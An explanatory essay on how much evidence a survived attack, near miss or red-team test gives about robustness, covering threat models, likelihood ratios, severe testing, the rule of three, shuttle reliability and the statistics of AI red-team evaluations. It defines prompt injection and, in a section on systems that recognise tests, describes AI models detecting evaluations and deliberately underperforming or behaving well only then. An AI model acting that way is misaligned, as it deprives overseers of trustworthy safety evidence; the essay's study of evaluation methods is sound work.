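# What surviving an attack, a near miss or a red-team test shows about robustness

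## What a survived attack is and what people infer from it

When a system survives an attack, an accident or a deliberate test, the people responsible for it usually take this as evidence that it is strong. People make the same inference in computer security, industrial safety and military history, and more recently in testing AI systems. The inference is natural and sometimes sound, but how much the outcome supports it depends on details beyond the fact of survival.

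In an invented case, a mid-sized engineering firm finds intruders on its network. They got in with a stolen password on a Thursday, moved between several machines over the weekend, and were gone by Monday. The design files, the only thing the firm owns that a thief would much want, are still in place. The head of security tells the board that the defences held, and the board postpones a planned upgrade for a year.

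The head of security may be right, but the board knows only that the intruders left, apparently without the files, and not why.

### Robust against what

A robust system can withstand a stated class of attacks or failures, so calling a system robust means little until someone names the class. The firm's network might be robust against criminals who try leaked passwords in bulk but not against an employee with a grudge. Someone also has to define failure, because the firm could count it as a failure if an intruder reads a few emails, or only if an intruder steals the design files.

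Security researchers write down the class of attacks as a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for people who build defences for machine-learning systems, describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For an image classifier, it might let the attacker alter every pixel, each by no more than a tiny amount. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated threat model, a claimed defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. They add that someone who fools the classifier with a kind of change the threat model excluded has found out something useful but has not broken the defence, because its designers never claimed to stop that kind of change.

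A security claim must name the class of attacks it covers, even when it rests on a mathematical proof. In the late 1990s, DFC was a candidate cipher for a new encryption standard to be chosen by NIST, the US standards institute. It came with proofs that part of its design made it secure against some forms of attack under a particular mathematical model. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, cryptographers then applied attacks from outside that model to cut-down versions of DFC, which raised doubts about the value of the proofs. DFC's submitters conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it still added something.

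AI developers face the same problem of scope. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that its developers used to make OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "highly robust to prompt injections and other types of attacks". A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the AI system will read, such as a web page, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. The developers add that GPT-Red has so far had less training on attacks that use images or other media, attacks that take place over several turns of conversation, and attempts to get around the model's content rules. The claim is therefore probably more reliable for prompt injections than for other types of attacks.

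### Decisive and non-decisive outcomes

An outcome is decisive when it settles whether the system can withstand the class of attacks in question. A successful attack is usually decisive. If the intruders had taken the files, the network would not have been robust against intruders like them. Surviving an attack settles much less. Herley (2016) describes this asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure, because the protection has to last into the future and the bad event may not have happened yet. He mentions that he used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not show that the password was strong.

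Survival can still prove a narrower claim. If a locksmith works on a safe for an hour with a particular drill and does not get in, then the safe resisted that drill for an hour. The inference becomes unreliable when the owner drops the limits on time and method.

An outcome is non-decisive when the attack did not break the target, but the event did not show that a stronger, luckier or later attack would fail. The firm's weekend is an example. Such outcomes come from real attacks, accidents, and tests that the owner commissions.

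Real attackers have their own purposes, and the defender can seldom ask them afterwards what they wanted or why they stopped. An accident has no attacker, and the difficulty is to work out how much chance contributed. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by chance. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, require "some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster" that chance alone averts. A ship has had a near miss if it drifts over a reef because the tide happens to be high, but not if it steers round the reef with plenty of room. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and feel safer after them, a pattern that many people also see in the shuttle flights before the Challenger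 disaster.

The owner of a system can learn more from a commissioned test than from a real attack, because the owner can ask the testers what they tried and for how long. A red team consists of people or programs that an organisation commissions to attack a system to find its weaknesses. NIST's *red team*, a US government glossary entry, describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" that also demonstrates what works for the defenders, so on this definition a failed attack is supposed to be informative too.

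A test or campaign has a null result when it ends and nobody has observed a successful attack or a harmful output. This may mean that there was nothing to find or that the team missed something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates red-teaming as an effective way to find vulnerabilities in AI systems but notes that red teams "sometimes fail to identify vulnerabilities". Counting successes does not always help either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that when people compare AI systems by attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, they often compare unlike things or rely on poor measurements, so the figures do not support a conclusion about which system is safer.

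### Four ways to come through

What happened during the event matters as much as where it came from. If intruders came and the firm's files are still there, at least four different accounts of the firm could explain it.

In one case, the intruders tried to reach the file server and its access controls blocked them, so the firm repelled the attack. In another, they could move freely among the office machines but could not cross into the part of the network that holds the designs, so the attack got in and the firm contained it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes measures that resist a cyberattack, such as a second login check, from measures that absorb one, such as dividing a network so that infected parts can be cut off. Containment is an achievement, but it also means that the outer defence failed, and a board that is told only that "the defences held"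 will not learn this.

In the other two stories, the defences deserve little or no credit. In one, the intruders could have opened the file server on Sunday night but left for reasons that nobody at the firm knows. Perhaps they found a richer victim or intend to come back. In the other, they never seriously tried, because they wanted a few machines from which to send spam and didn't know that the design files existed.

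The head of security's summary fits the first pair of stories but not the second. The firm needs its logs to tell the two pairs apart, and the logs may not contain enough information.

### The inference in steps

Set out in full, the reasoning that led the board to postpone its upgrade runs like this:

1. Someone attacked the network.
2. The attack did not break it.
3. The network is robust.
4. The network will withstand the next attack.

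Surviving an intrusion is evidence that a network is robust only if the intrusion was a serious attempt by people who were able to succeed. The cryptographer Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, made this point about cracking contests, in which a company offers a prize to anyone who can break its product and treats an unclaimed prize as proof of security. He imagined offering $10,000 to the first person to break into his home and steal a book. If nobody collected, perhaps no competent burglar had heard about the offer, or the competent ones were busy.

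To conclude that an attack failed, the defender has to assume they would have noticed if it had succeeded. Schneier's burglars might have got in, looked around, and decided to return when there was something worth more than the prize. They might also have ignored the locks and forged the title to the house. A thief can copy the firm's designs and leave the originals in place, so finding the designs still on the server is weak evidence that nobody took them.

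Inferring "it is robust" from "it did not break" assumes that the defences account for the outcome, so that a weaker network would have fared worse, and that this attack represents the whole class the firm cares about. People who built the defence are badly placed to question either assumption. Carlini and colleagues warn that after much work on a defence "it is easy to assume that the defense is indeed robust", especially when standard attacks have just failed against it. They tell designers to then try as hard as they can to show that it does not work.

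The last step assumes that the next attack will resemble the previous one, and that neither the system nor its surroundings will have changed in a way that matters. Even a formal proof can fail to protect against a new kind of attack. *SoK* (2024), a study of guarantees in software security, describes seL4, an operating-system core whose developers had proved mathematically that information could flow through its storage only as the security policy allowed. Five years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a weakness in the underlying processor that violated the property the developers had proved. A change in surroundings can also make a system unsafe without an attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe on streets full of other self-driving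 cars.

All of these assumptions might be true of the firm, and it could check some of them. For example, it could look at the weekend's outgoing traffic for signs that someone copied the files.

### How far an outcome should move a belief

The outcome rarely settles the matter, so it helps to ask how much it should shift an opinion. Probability theory has a standard way to calculate this, which doctors use to interpret diagnostic tests. It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* describes the calculation: multiply the prior odds (the odds before the evidence) by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds (the odds after it).

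*Likelihood ratios* defines the likelihood ratio in medicine as the probability of a given test result in a patient who has the disorder, divided by the probability of the same result in someone who does not. For a survived attack, it is the probability of the observed outcome if the system is robust, divided by its probability if the system is fragile. A ratio above 1 favours robustness, a ratio below 1 favours fragility, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

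Suppose a well-informed outsider had given the firm one chance in four of being robust against intruders of this kind. The prior odds are 1 to 3. Suppose too that a robust firm would come through such a weekend with its files nine times in ten, and a fragile one six times in ten, because many intruders leave for reasons of their own. Then

likelihood ratio = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

posterior odds = (1 / 3) × 1.5 = 1 / 2

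Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of one in three, so the outsider's confidence has risen from 25% to about 33%. She should still think the network is more likely fragile than robust. If the files had been lost, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.4, or one quarter, and her confidence would have dropped to about 8%. On these figures, she would learn much more from a loss than from a survival.

The figures are made up, and the "six times in ten" is the hardest to estimate because it describes what would have happened to a different, weaker firm. The prior odds can at least be based on how similar systems have fared. For the most capable AI models, the Singapore document reports that human experts and attack programs can consistently extract harmful behaviour. A claim that a new model resists all such attacks therefore starts from low odds, and a null result would have to be strong evidence to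 make it probable.

### Two opposite errors

One error is to treat survival as proof. The board acted as though the likelihood ratio were enormous, meaning that a fragile network would almost certainly have lost its files. The error is tempting because a strong network would have produced the same outcome. Herley's asymmetry counts against this inference, and so does every hidden assumption in the four steps.

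The other error is to treat survival as worthless evidence, which amounts to fixing the ratio at 1. People who have watched the first error cause damage are prone to this one. Schneier ended his burglary example with "The contest proved nothing", and he was right about a contest that no able burglar entered. But in the same essay he says that people trust ciphers such as DES and RSA because experts have analysed them for years, even decades. That trust would make no sense if the experts' failure to find a practical break counted for nothing.

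Carlini and colleagues regard a powerful adversary's failure to make a system misbehave as strong evidence that random bad luck won't make it misbehave either. Random testing gives much weaker assurance, because a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion.

Dismissing survival as evidence also creates a practical problem. Herley points out that any newly observed or imagined attack can justify adding a security measure, but no possible observation can justify removing one, so measures pile up and nobody has a systematic way to rank them. A head of security who gives no weight to quiet years or failed intrusions will have trouble telling the board which defences it could do without.

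How often a fragile network would have survived the same weekend mostly determines which error the firm's board is closer to making. Nobody has yet told the board anything about how often that would happen.

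## When survival distinguishes a strong system from a weak one

Survival is evidence of robustness only to the extent that a fragile system would probably have failed. The engineering firm's board therefore cannot judge what the weekend shows about its network without some idea of how a weaker network would have done.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, builds a general account of evidence on this idea. On her account, data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, which requires two things:

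1. The data agree with the claim, so the claim passes.
2. If the claim were false, it would very probably not have passed so well.

The word "severity" comes from Karl Popper, who held that a theory deserves credit for surviving serious attempts to refute it. Mayo measures severity by the probability in the second condition. She adds that sincere effort to find flaws is not enough, so a red team that worked hard for a month may still have run a weak test. In the earlier example, a fragile firm would have kept its files six times in ten, so the claim "our network is robust" passed with a severity of only 40%.

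Severity depends on the claim being tested, so the same result can test a modest claim well and an ambitious one badly. Mayo gives the example of a plant that discharges warm water. A hundred measurements average 152°F, with a standard error of one degree. The claim that the true mean exceeds 151°F passes with a severity of 0.84, but the claim that it exceeds 153°F passes with only 0.16, because a true mean of 153°F would usually have produced a higher average. Similarly, the firm's weekend might be a fair test of whether the network withstands petty criminals but a poor test of whether it withstands a foreign intelligence service.

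Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, also separates how probable a claim is from how well tested it is. A network designed by excellent engineers may well be robust, but if the intruders only wanted to send spam, surviving the weekend adds no evidence that it is. When a test has a high chance of detecting any flaw that matters, however, Mayo treats surviving it as evidence that no such flaw exists.

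### Two red teams with the same success rate

Suppose an owner thinks it equally likely that a system is robust or fragile, and hires a red team that breaks 90% of fragile systems and 10% of robust ones. The team fails to break this one. A robust system would produce that outcome 90% of the time and a fragile one 10% of the time, so

likelihood ratio = 0.90 / 0.10 = 9

The odds move from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, and the owner's belief in robustness rises from 50% to 90%.

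Now suppose the owner had hired a more aggressive team, which also breaks 90% of fragile systems but breaks 85% of robust ones as well. If this team fails,

likelihood ratio = 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5

and belief rises only to 60%. The aggressive team's failure is a surprise whichever kind of system it faced, and the most likely explanation may be that the team had a bad week.

The two tests are equally severe on Mayo's second condition alone, because each team would have broken a fragile system nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio differs between them because it also depends on how often a robust system would have survived. Mayo's first condition helps a little to distinguish them, since one version of it requires the outcome to be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The aggressive team's failure only just meets that standard, because a robust system would have survived 15%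 of the time and a fragile one 10%.

Owners can still benefit from testing against formidable attackers. If the aggressive team broke 99% of fragile systems instead of 90%, robust systems would survive 15 times as often as fragile ones (0.15 / 0.01), and surviving the team's attack would raise belief that a system is robust to about 94%. The owner needs to know this ratio, which can't be inferred from the team's reputation.

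### Which rivals, and which results

"Fragile" covers many weaknesses, and surviving an attack may rule out some of them but not others. Mayo's objection to relying on likelihood ratios starts from this problem. In an example she takes from her opponents, someone sees one white swan and compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. The sighting refutes the second hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first is infinite. But the sighting hardly tests the claim that 90% are white, because it does little to exclude 30%, 60% or 100%.

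The firm's board could make the same mistake by comparing a robust network only with a crudely weak one. Suppose a robust network would have kept its files through the weekend 90% of the time. Suppose also that half of all fragile networks are crudely weak and would have kept their files 10% of the time, while the other half have a single hidden flaw and would have kept them 85% of the time. If the board started with even odds that its network was robust, keeping the files raises that probability to about 65%. The result is mainly evidence against crude weakness. If the network is fragile, the chance that it has a hidden flaw has risen from 50% to 89%.

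Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, defend the likelihood ratio, which statisticians call a Bayes factor when comparing two hypotheses. They answer that testers should choose plausible rivals that make clearly different predictions. They point out that if the rival hypothesis is that fewer than 80% of swans are white, a single white swan is weak evidence and testers need a large sample. Both sides accept that the ratio depends on the rival, but they disagree over whether comparing claims with chosen rivals can be a severe test.

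They also disagree about selective testing. Suppose an owner hires the first red team five times, each time starting afresh on an unchanged system, and shows the board only a campaign that the system survived. Taken alone, that campaign has a ratio of 9. But a fragile system would survive at least one of five campaigns 41% of the time. If the board knows that the owner was free to pick, the ratio falls to about 2.4 and belief that the system is strong rises only to 71%. Mayo argues that a report must account for this freedom to select, because a ratio calculated from the chosen result does not reflect it. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that their measure of the evidence does not depend on how severe the test was, and look for severity beforehand in the design of the experiment.

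A board can resolve most of this by looking at the full record. If it learns that the other four campaigns succeeded, the five results together give odds of 729 to 1 that the system is fragile, and the board doesn't need a special rule about selection.

### Describing the outcome in full

Reporting only that a system "survived" can leave out evidence, because the word covers both repelling an attack and containing one. In the next example, which uses invented figures, a robust system repels an attack with probability 0.83, lets the attackers in but contains them with probability 0.15, and succumbs with probability 0.02. For a fragile system the probabilities are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The owner again starts out considering the system equally likely to be robust or fragile.

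| What the owner learns | If robust | If fragile | Likelihood ratio | Belief in robustness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system repelled the attack | 0.83 | 0.30 | 2.77 | 73% |
| Attackers breached it and the owner contained them | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 25% |
| The system succumbed | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 7% |
| "It survived" (repelled or contained) | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 57% |

An owner who is 50% confident that a system is strong rises to about 57% on hearing only that it survived an attack. If the owner hears that attackers breached the system before anyone contained them, confidence should fall to 25%, even though both descriptions are true of the same event. The 57% is an average over two kinds of survival, one encouraging and one worrying, so an owner who knows which kind occurred has no reason to use it.

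Staff who watch a breach being contained are right to become more confident that the system is robust, but the board should end the week much less confident than it began, because it has also learned that the breach happened. The board started at 50%. A breach happens to 17% of robust systems and 70% of fragile ones, so learning of the breach should lower the board's confidence to about 20%. Once attackers are inside, robust systems contain them 88% of the time and fragile ones 64% of the time, so learning of the containment should raise it only to 25%.

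The owner should decide what counts as failure before the attack. Mayo uses the story of a Texas marksman who draws a target around a cluster of bullet holes and credits himself with good aim. A head of security does much the same by deciding, after a breach, that only the theft of design files would have counted as failure.

### Measuring a test in bits

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AI models. She expresses the evidence in a null result in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a testing procedure draws harmful output from a model whose risk is too high, and *q*₀ the probability that it does so from a model whose risk is acceptable. The discrimination of one trial is then

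κ = | log₂ [ (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀) ] |

If a team's campaigns succeed at a rate of 0.9 against a weak model and 0.1 against a strong one, one failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is strong, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 9. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence if only one prompt in a thousand drew harm from the risky model. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than one failed campaign at the first pair of rates. If both rates are 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence. A developer who publishes only the success rate against a weak model, *q*₁, has left out the success rate against a strong model, which is the only figure that differs between these cases.

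Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026. She describes its mathematics as elementary, and the statistical bound behind its main results dates from 1983. The rates are illustrative rather than measured on a real red team. The formula is useful mainly because it shows which numbers a developer would have to supply.

A related measure, used by Van Dongen and colleagues, gives the value of a test before anyone runs it. It is the absolute value of the logarithm of the Bayes factor, averaged over all possible results. For the system that can repel an attack, contain it or succumb, the average is about 0.8 bits if the owner records only whether the system survived. Recording which of the three happened raises it to about 1.8 bits, so the owner could expect to learn more than twice as much from the same attack.

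Suppose an expert spends a day trying to get harmful instructions out of an AI model and sends a hundred messages without success. Kaur counts this as one survived trial, not a hundred. The messages are not independent, because the expert worded each one in light of the previous replies, and if the whole approach was wrong, all hundred would fail together. For a second trial, somebody must run the procedure again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Even a new operator may not be fully independent, since two people who learned the same techniques can miss the same flaw. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her framework in their own favour by counting messages as trials.

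To interpret a null result, testers need to know how often their procedure succeeds against a model that really is unsafe. Kaur proposes measuring this with a positive control, in which testers use the same attack on a reference model that they know has the dangerous capability and record how often they find it. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate, and that without it "a null result cannot be weighed at all".

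This is right if weighing the evidence means putting a number on it, although a reader who knows something about the red team could still make a rough guess. How often the team breaks acceptable models is harder to measure, because the testers would need a model they already know to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit where no estimate is available. If a team breaks its positive controls 90% of the time, and its owners are confident that it breaks no more than half of acceptable models, the likelihood ratio for a null result is at least 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. That would raise belief in the model's safety from 50% to at least 83%.

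### A system that recognises the test

A positive control gives the wrong answer if the system under test detects the test and therefore behaves differently from the control. For example, a warehouse guard who usually sleeps through his night shift will stay awake and catch the testers if he hears which night they are coming. The warehouse will pass the test but remain easy to rob on every other night.

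A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness if some fragile systems recognise the test and then behave exactly as a robust system would. For the team that breaks 90% of fragile systems and 10% of robust ones, the likelihood ratio for a failed attack is 9 when no fragile system recognises the test. It falls to 3 if a quarter of them do, 1.8 if half do, and about 1.1 if 90% do. A ratio of 1.1 would raise an owner's confidence that the system is robust from 50% to 52%. If every fragile system recognises the test, the ratio is 1 and the result is worthless. A robust system may recognise the test too, but this doesn't change the ratio, since it would have behaved well anyway.

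Repeating the test does not solve the problem if the same systems recognise it each time. Suppose again that half of all fragile systems recognise it. The first failed campaign gives a ratio of 1.8, but further failures cannot raise the combined ratio above 2, because the fragile systems that recognise the test survive each campaign as often as robust systems do. If the owner starts with a 50% belief that the system is robust, that belief can't rise above 67%.

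Kaur gives a general form of this argument. If a model infers that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy in response, the testers see only the behavior that strategy produces. However many tests they run, they can't learn more about the model's safety than they would from knowing the strategy itself. Kaur cites work showing that AI models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. She does not claim to have proved how tight the limit is.

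The owner of such a system would learn more from a test that the system can't tell apart from ordinary use. If the positive control is a model that misbehaves openly, the procedure will look more sensitive than it is against a model that hides its behaviour during tests. Kaur warns that a null result is then weaker evidence than her formula indicates.

### Safety activities that cannot reveal a problem

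A test can be worthless even if the target does not recognise it as a test. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) examines inspections, tests and reviews that took place before four major accidents or failures. It uses the term "probative blindness" for activities that give people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems".

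A test cannot distinguish a strong system from a weak one if it cannot detect the relevant defects. The company that made the lithium-ion batteries for the Boeing 787 put every battery through a CT scanner to look for stray debris and wrinkles in the windings, and it rejected fewer than one in a hundred. After two aircraft had battery failures in January 2013, investigators found that the scanners could not show either defect at the resolution settings used. When they took apart batteries already in service, they found numerous defects. A clean scan was therefore about as likely for a battery with these defects as for one without them, a likelihood ratio of about 1. Scanning a battery with a known wrinkle, as a positive control, would probably have exposed the problem in an afternoon.

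Audits can also check for the wrong thing. An Australian government home insulation programme, launched in 2009, initially audited less than 1% of installations. The auditors focused on fraud and prioritised paperwork over technical inspection. Four installers died, two of them electrocuted after metal staples were used with foil insulation. Checking paperwork for fraud could not have shown whether a staple was about to go through a cable.

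In 2010, a pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig correctly showed that the well was not sealed. The crew had to check whether a cement barrier was keeping oil and gas out of the well, so they lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and watched whether it rose. It rose in each of the first three tests. The crew blamed a "bladder effect", meaning that pressure in the surrounding pipe was squeezing the drill pipe. They then ran a revised test on a smaller pipe, where the pressure stayed low, and accepted that result even though the pressure in the drill pipe remained high. The well blew out, and eleven people died.

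Readings from the pressure gauge could distinguish a sound barrier from a failed one. But the managers relied on the crew's verdict, and a crew that explains away every bad reading will announce a pass in either case. The likelihood ratio must therefore use the probability that people *report* a pass when the system is fragile, which depends partly on their willingness to believe bad news. Rae and Alexander suggest that people are least willing to believe it when they already think the system is safe, when they define success as finding no problems, or when they have no time to fix any they find.

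They present these causes as cautious hypotheses. They chose cases that ended badly and worked from accident reports written in hindsight, so their study can't show how often similar activities succeed. Another difficulty is that they define a blind activity partly by its failure to change anyone's belief about safety. Even an excellent test will change beliefs very little if the system passes and everyone already trusted it for good reasons.

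One proposal is to study organisations that have not had an accident and measure how often their safety activities lead to a significant change in design or operations. If an activity never does, it may be failing to detect problems, or there may have been none to find. The organisation could find out which by planting a fault and seeing whether anyone reports it.

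## How many survived attacks are enough

Passing a test that can expose a weakness is more informative when the system does it repeatedly. The firm's system has survived one weekend, and the board might reasonably ask how many more it must survive before an upgrade can safely be postponed. If every attack is independent and has the same chance of success, the board can calculate the answer.

### The rule of three

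Suppose each attack breaks the network with probability *p*. The network then survives *n* attacks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

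*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for judging reports of operations without complications. After 300 operations without a particular complication, a surgeon can put its rate below about 1%. The paper gives the rule for more than 30 patients. Shorter records need the exact equation, which puts the upper bound at 26% after ten survived attacks and 95% after one. By this standard, the attack the firm survived that weekend rules out only a network that would lose its files in more than 95% of such attacks.

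The 95% is a severity in Mayo's sense, which means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a run of *n* attacks would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below the bound.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining these bounds compounds their pessimism. For example, if 300 patients suffer neither of two complications, adding the two 1% bounds gives 2%, but applying the rule directly to "either complication", which nobody suffered, gives 1%. Comparing an upper bound with an observed rate can also mislead. A new operation with no deaths in 30 patients has an upper bound of about 10%, while an old one with 20 deaths in 1,000 has an observed rate of 2%, yet the new operation may well be safer.

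### Laplace's rule of succession

A board may want a best estimate of the risk instead of an upper limit. Laplace's rule of succession provides one by assuming that, before any attacks, every success rate *s* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* successes and no failures, the probability of another success is the average of *s*, with each value weighted by how probable it made the record:

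∫ *s*ⁿ⁺¹ d*s* / ∫ *s*ⁿ d*s* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Applied to the firm's weekend, it gives a probability of 2/3 that the network will survive the next attack.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied this formula to companies that trust a new product because their development method has always worked. After ten successful projects, the formula gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next will fail. They considered even this estimate optimistic, because software projects are seldom as similar as the formula assumes.

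Both rules assume independent trials with a constant failure rate. Laplace's rule also relies on a starting assumption that gives the first attack an even chance of succeeding. Few owners believe this about their own systems, and the estimate can be badly wrong if they have good evidence from elsewhere.

### Twenty-four shuttle flights

NASA flew 24 successful Space Shuttle missions before the Challenger accident of January 1986. For that record,

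95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%

Laplace's estimate = 1 / 26 ≈ 3.8%

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Both figures are far below the upper bound set by the flight record, so the record could not refute either of them.

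The 24 successful flights in a row were also weak evidence for either figure over the other. Their probability was 79% if the engineers were right and 99.98% if the managers were right, a likelihood ratio of about 1.27 in the managers' favour. An observer who initially gave the two figures equal odds should therefore have moved only to 56% for the managers. The loss on the next flight was 1,000 times as probable on the engineers' figure, so the full record of 25 flights favours the engineers by nearly 800 to 1.

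To claim with 95% confidence that the risk of losing a shuttle was no more than 1 in 100 per flight, NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss. A claim of 1 in 100,000 would have needed about 300,000, or one flight a day for 820 years, so the managers could not have learned their figure from the shuttle's own record. Feynman noted that if the risk were that small, a string of perfect flights would show only that it was probably below one in the number of flights so far. Even that inference is weak, because a shuttle with a risk of 1 in 24 would complete 24 flights safely 36% of the time.

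Other solid-fuel rockets provided more evidence, since 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 a more reasonable figure for mature designs, and perhaps below 1 in 100 with special care. The shuttle had two such boosters, so a 1 in 50 risk for each gives about 1 in 25 per mission. This is close to Laplace's estimate, which uses different evidence. NASA officials replied that the older figures came from unmanned rockets, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

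A constant failure rate was a fair assumption for these flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used 30 years of flight experience to reconstruct the risk at different stages of the programme. The risk did not fall appreciably during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It later fell in steps, mostly after accidents had revealed those causes. But the calculation leaves out useful information by counting a flight that came back with damaged seals the same as a flawless one.

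### Clean results in AI safety tests

Kaur applies the same arithmetic to AI models. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur argues that a developer should publish this bound instead of reporting only that nobody observed a harmful output.

A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would pass such a test 59% of the time, and would then give about 1,000 harmful answers to a million similar requests. Kaur calls such a pass a false certification. To keep the chance of one below 5% at that harm rate, testers would need 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight test suites she examined contains. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, they would need only 299, and seven of the eight suites have enough.

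The number also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. If the unsafe model's harm rate is 1 in 100 and the safe model's is half that, this takes 915 prompts without a harmful answer. It takes 9,204 if the unsafe model's rate is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. These numbers would only roughly halve if the safe model never gave a harmful answer.

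If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds that the system is safe once the harm rate falls below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, because nobody has measured the rates well. If a danger might be that rare, she recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger sets of prompts. They could also count borderline answers as harmful, which raises the rate that the test has to detect.

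Her results are also a reason not to dismiss clean tests. The table, calculated from her formulas, gives the likelihood ratio after 520 prompts for two models, one with half the harm rate of the other.

| Harm rate of the riskier model | Chance that it passes cleanly | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 14 in favour of the safer model | 6.8 in favour of the safer model |
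| 1 in 500 | 35% | 1.7 in favour of the safer model | 1.2 in favour of the riskier model |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1.3 in favour of the safer model | 1.5 in favour of the riskier model |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1.03 in favour of the safer model | 1.9 in favour of the riskier model |

For a test of this size, a clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful answer when the riskier model's harm rate is above about 1 in 750, and weaker evidence when harm is rarer. At the top of the table, even one harmful answer counts in the model's favour, because the riskier model should have produced about five and the safer one between two and three. These comparisons apply only when the question is how often the model does harm. If the question is whether it can produce a dangerous answer at all, one reproducible example is nearly conclusive, and 520 clean answers are very weak evidence that it can't.

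All these figures treat the prompts as independent, but people usually write them in families, by rewording a smaller number of templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153. The upper bound then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is only an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean result easier to obtain by luck.

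Testers also have to say what they are counting. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reports four problem cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and in one of the four cases about half of the answers were bad. As Kaur points out, readers can estimate the share of prompts that led to bad answers but not the share of answers that were bad, which is what a user would experience.

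### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft designers faced the problem of rare failures long before AI developers did. Civil aircraft must have a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system fails on average once in ten billion hours. One copy would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

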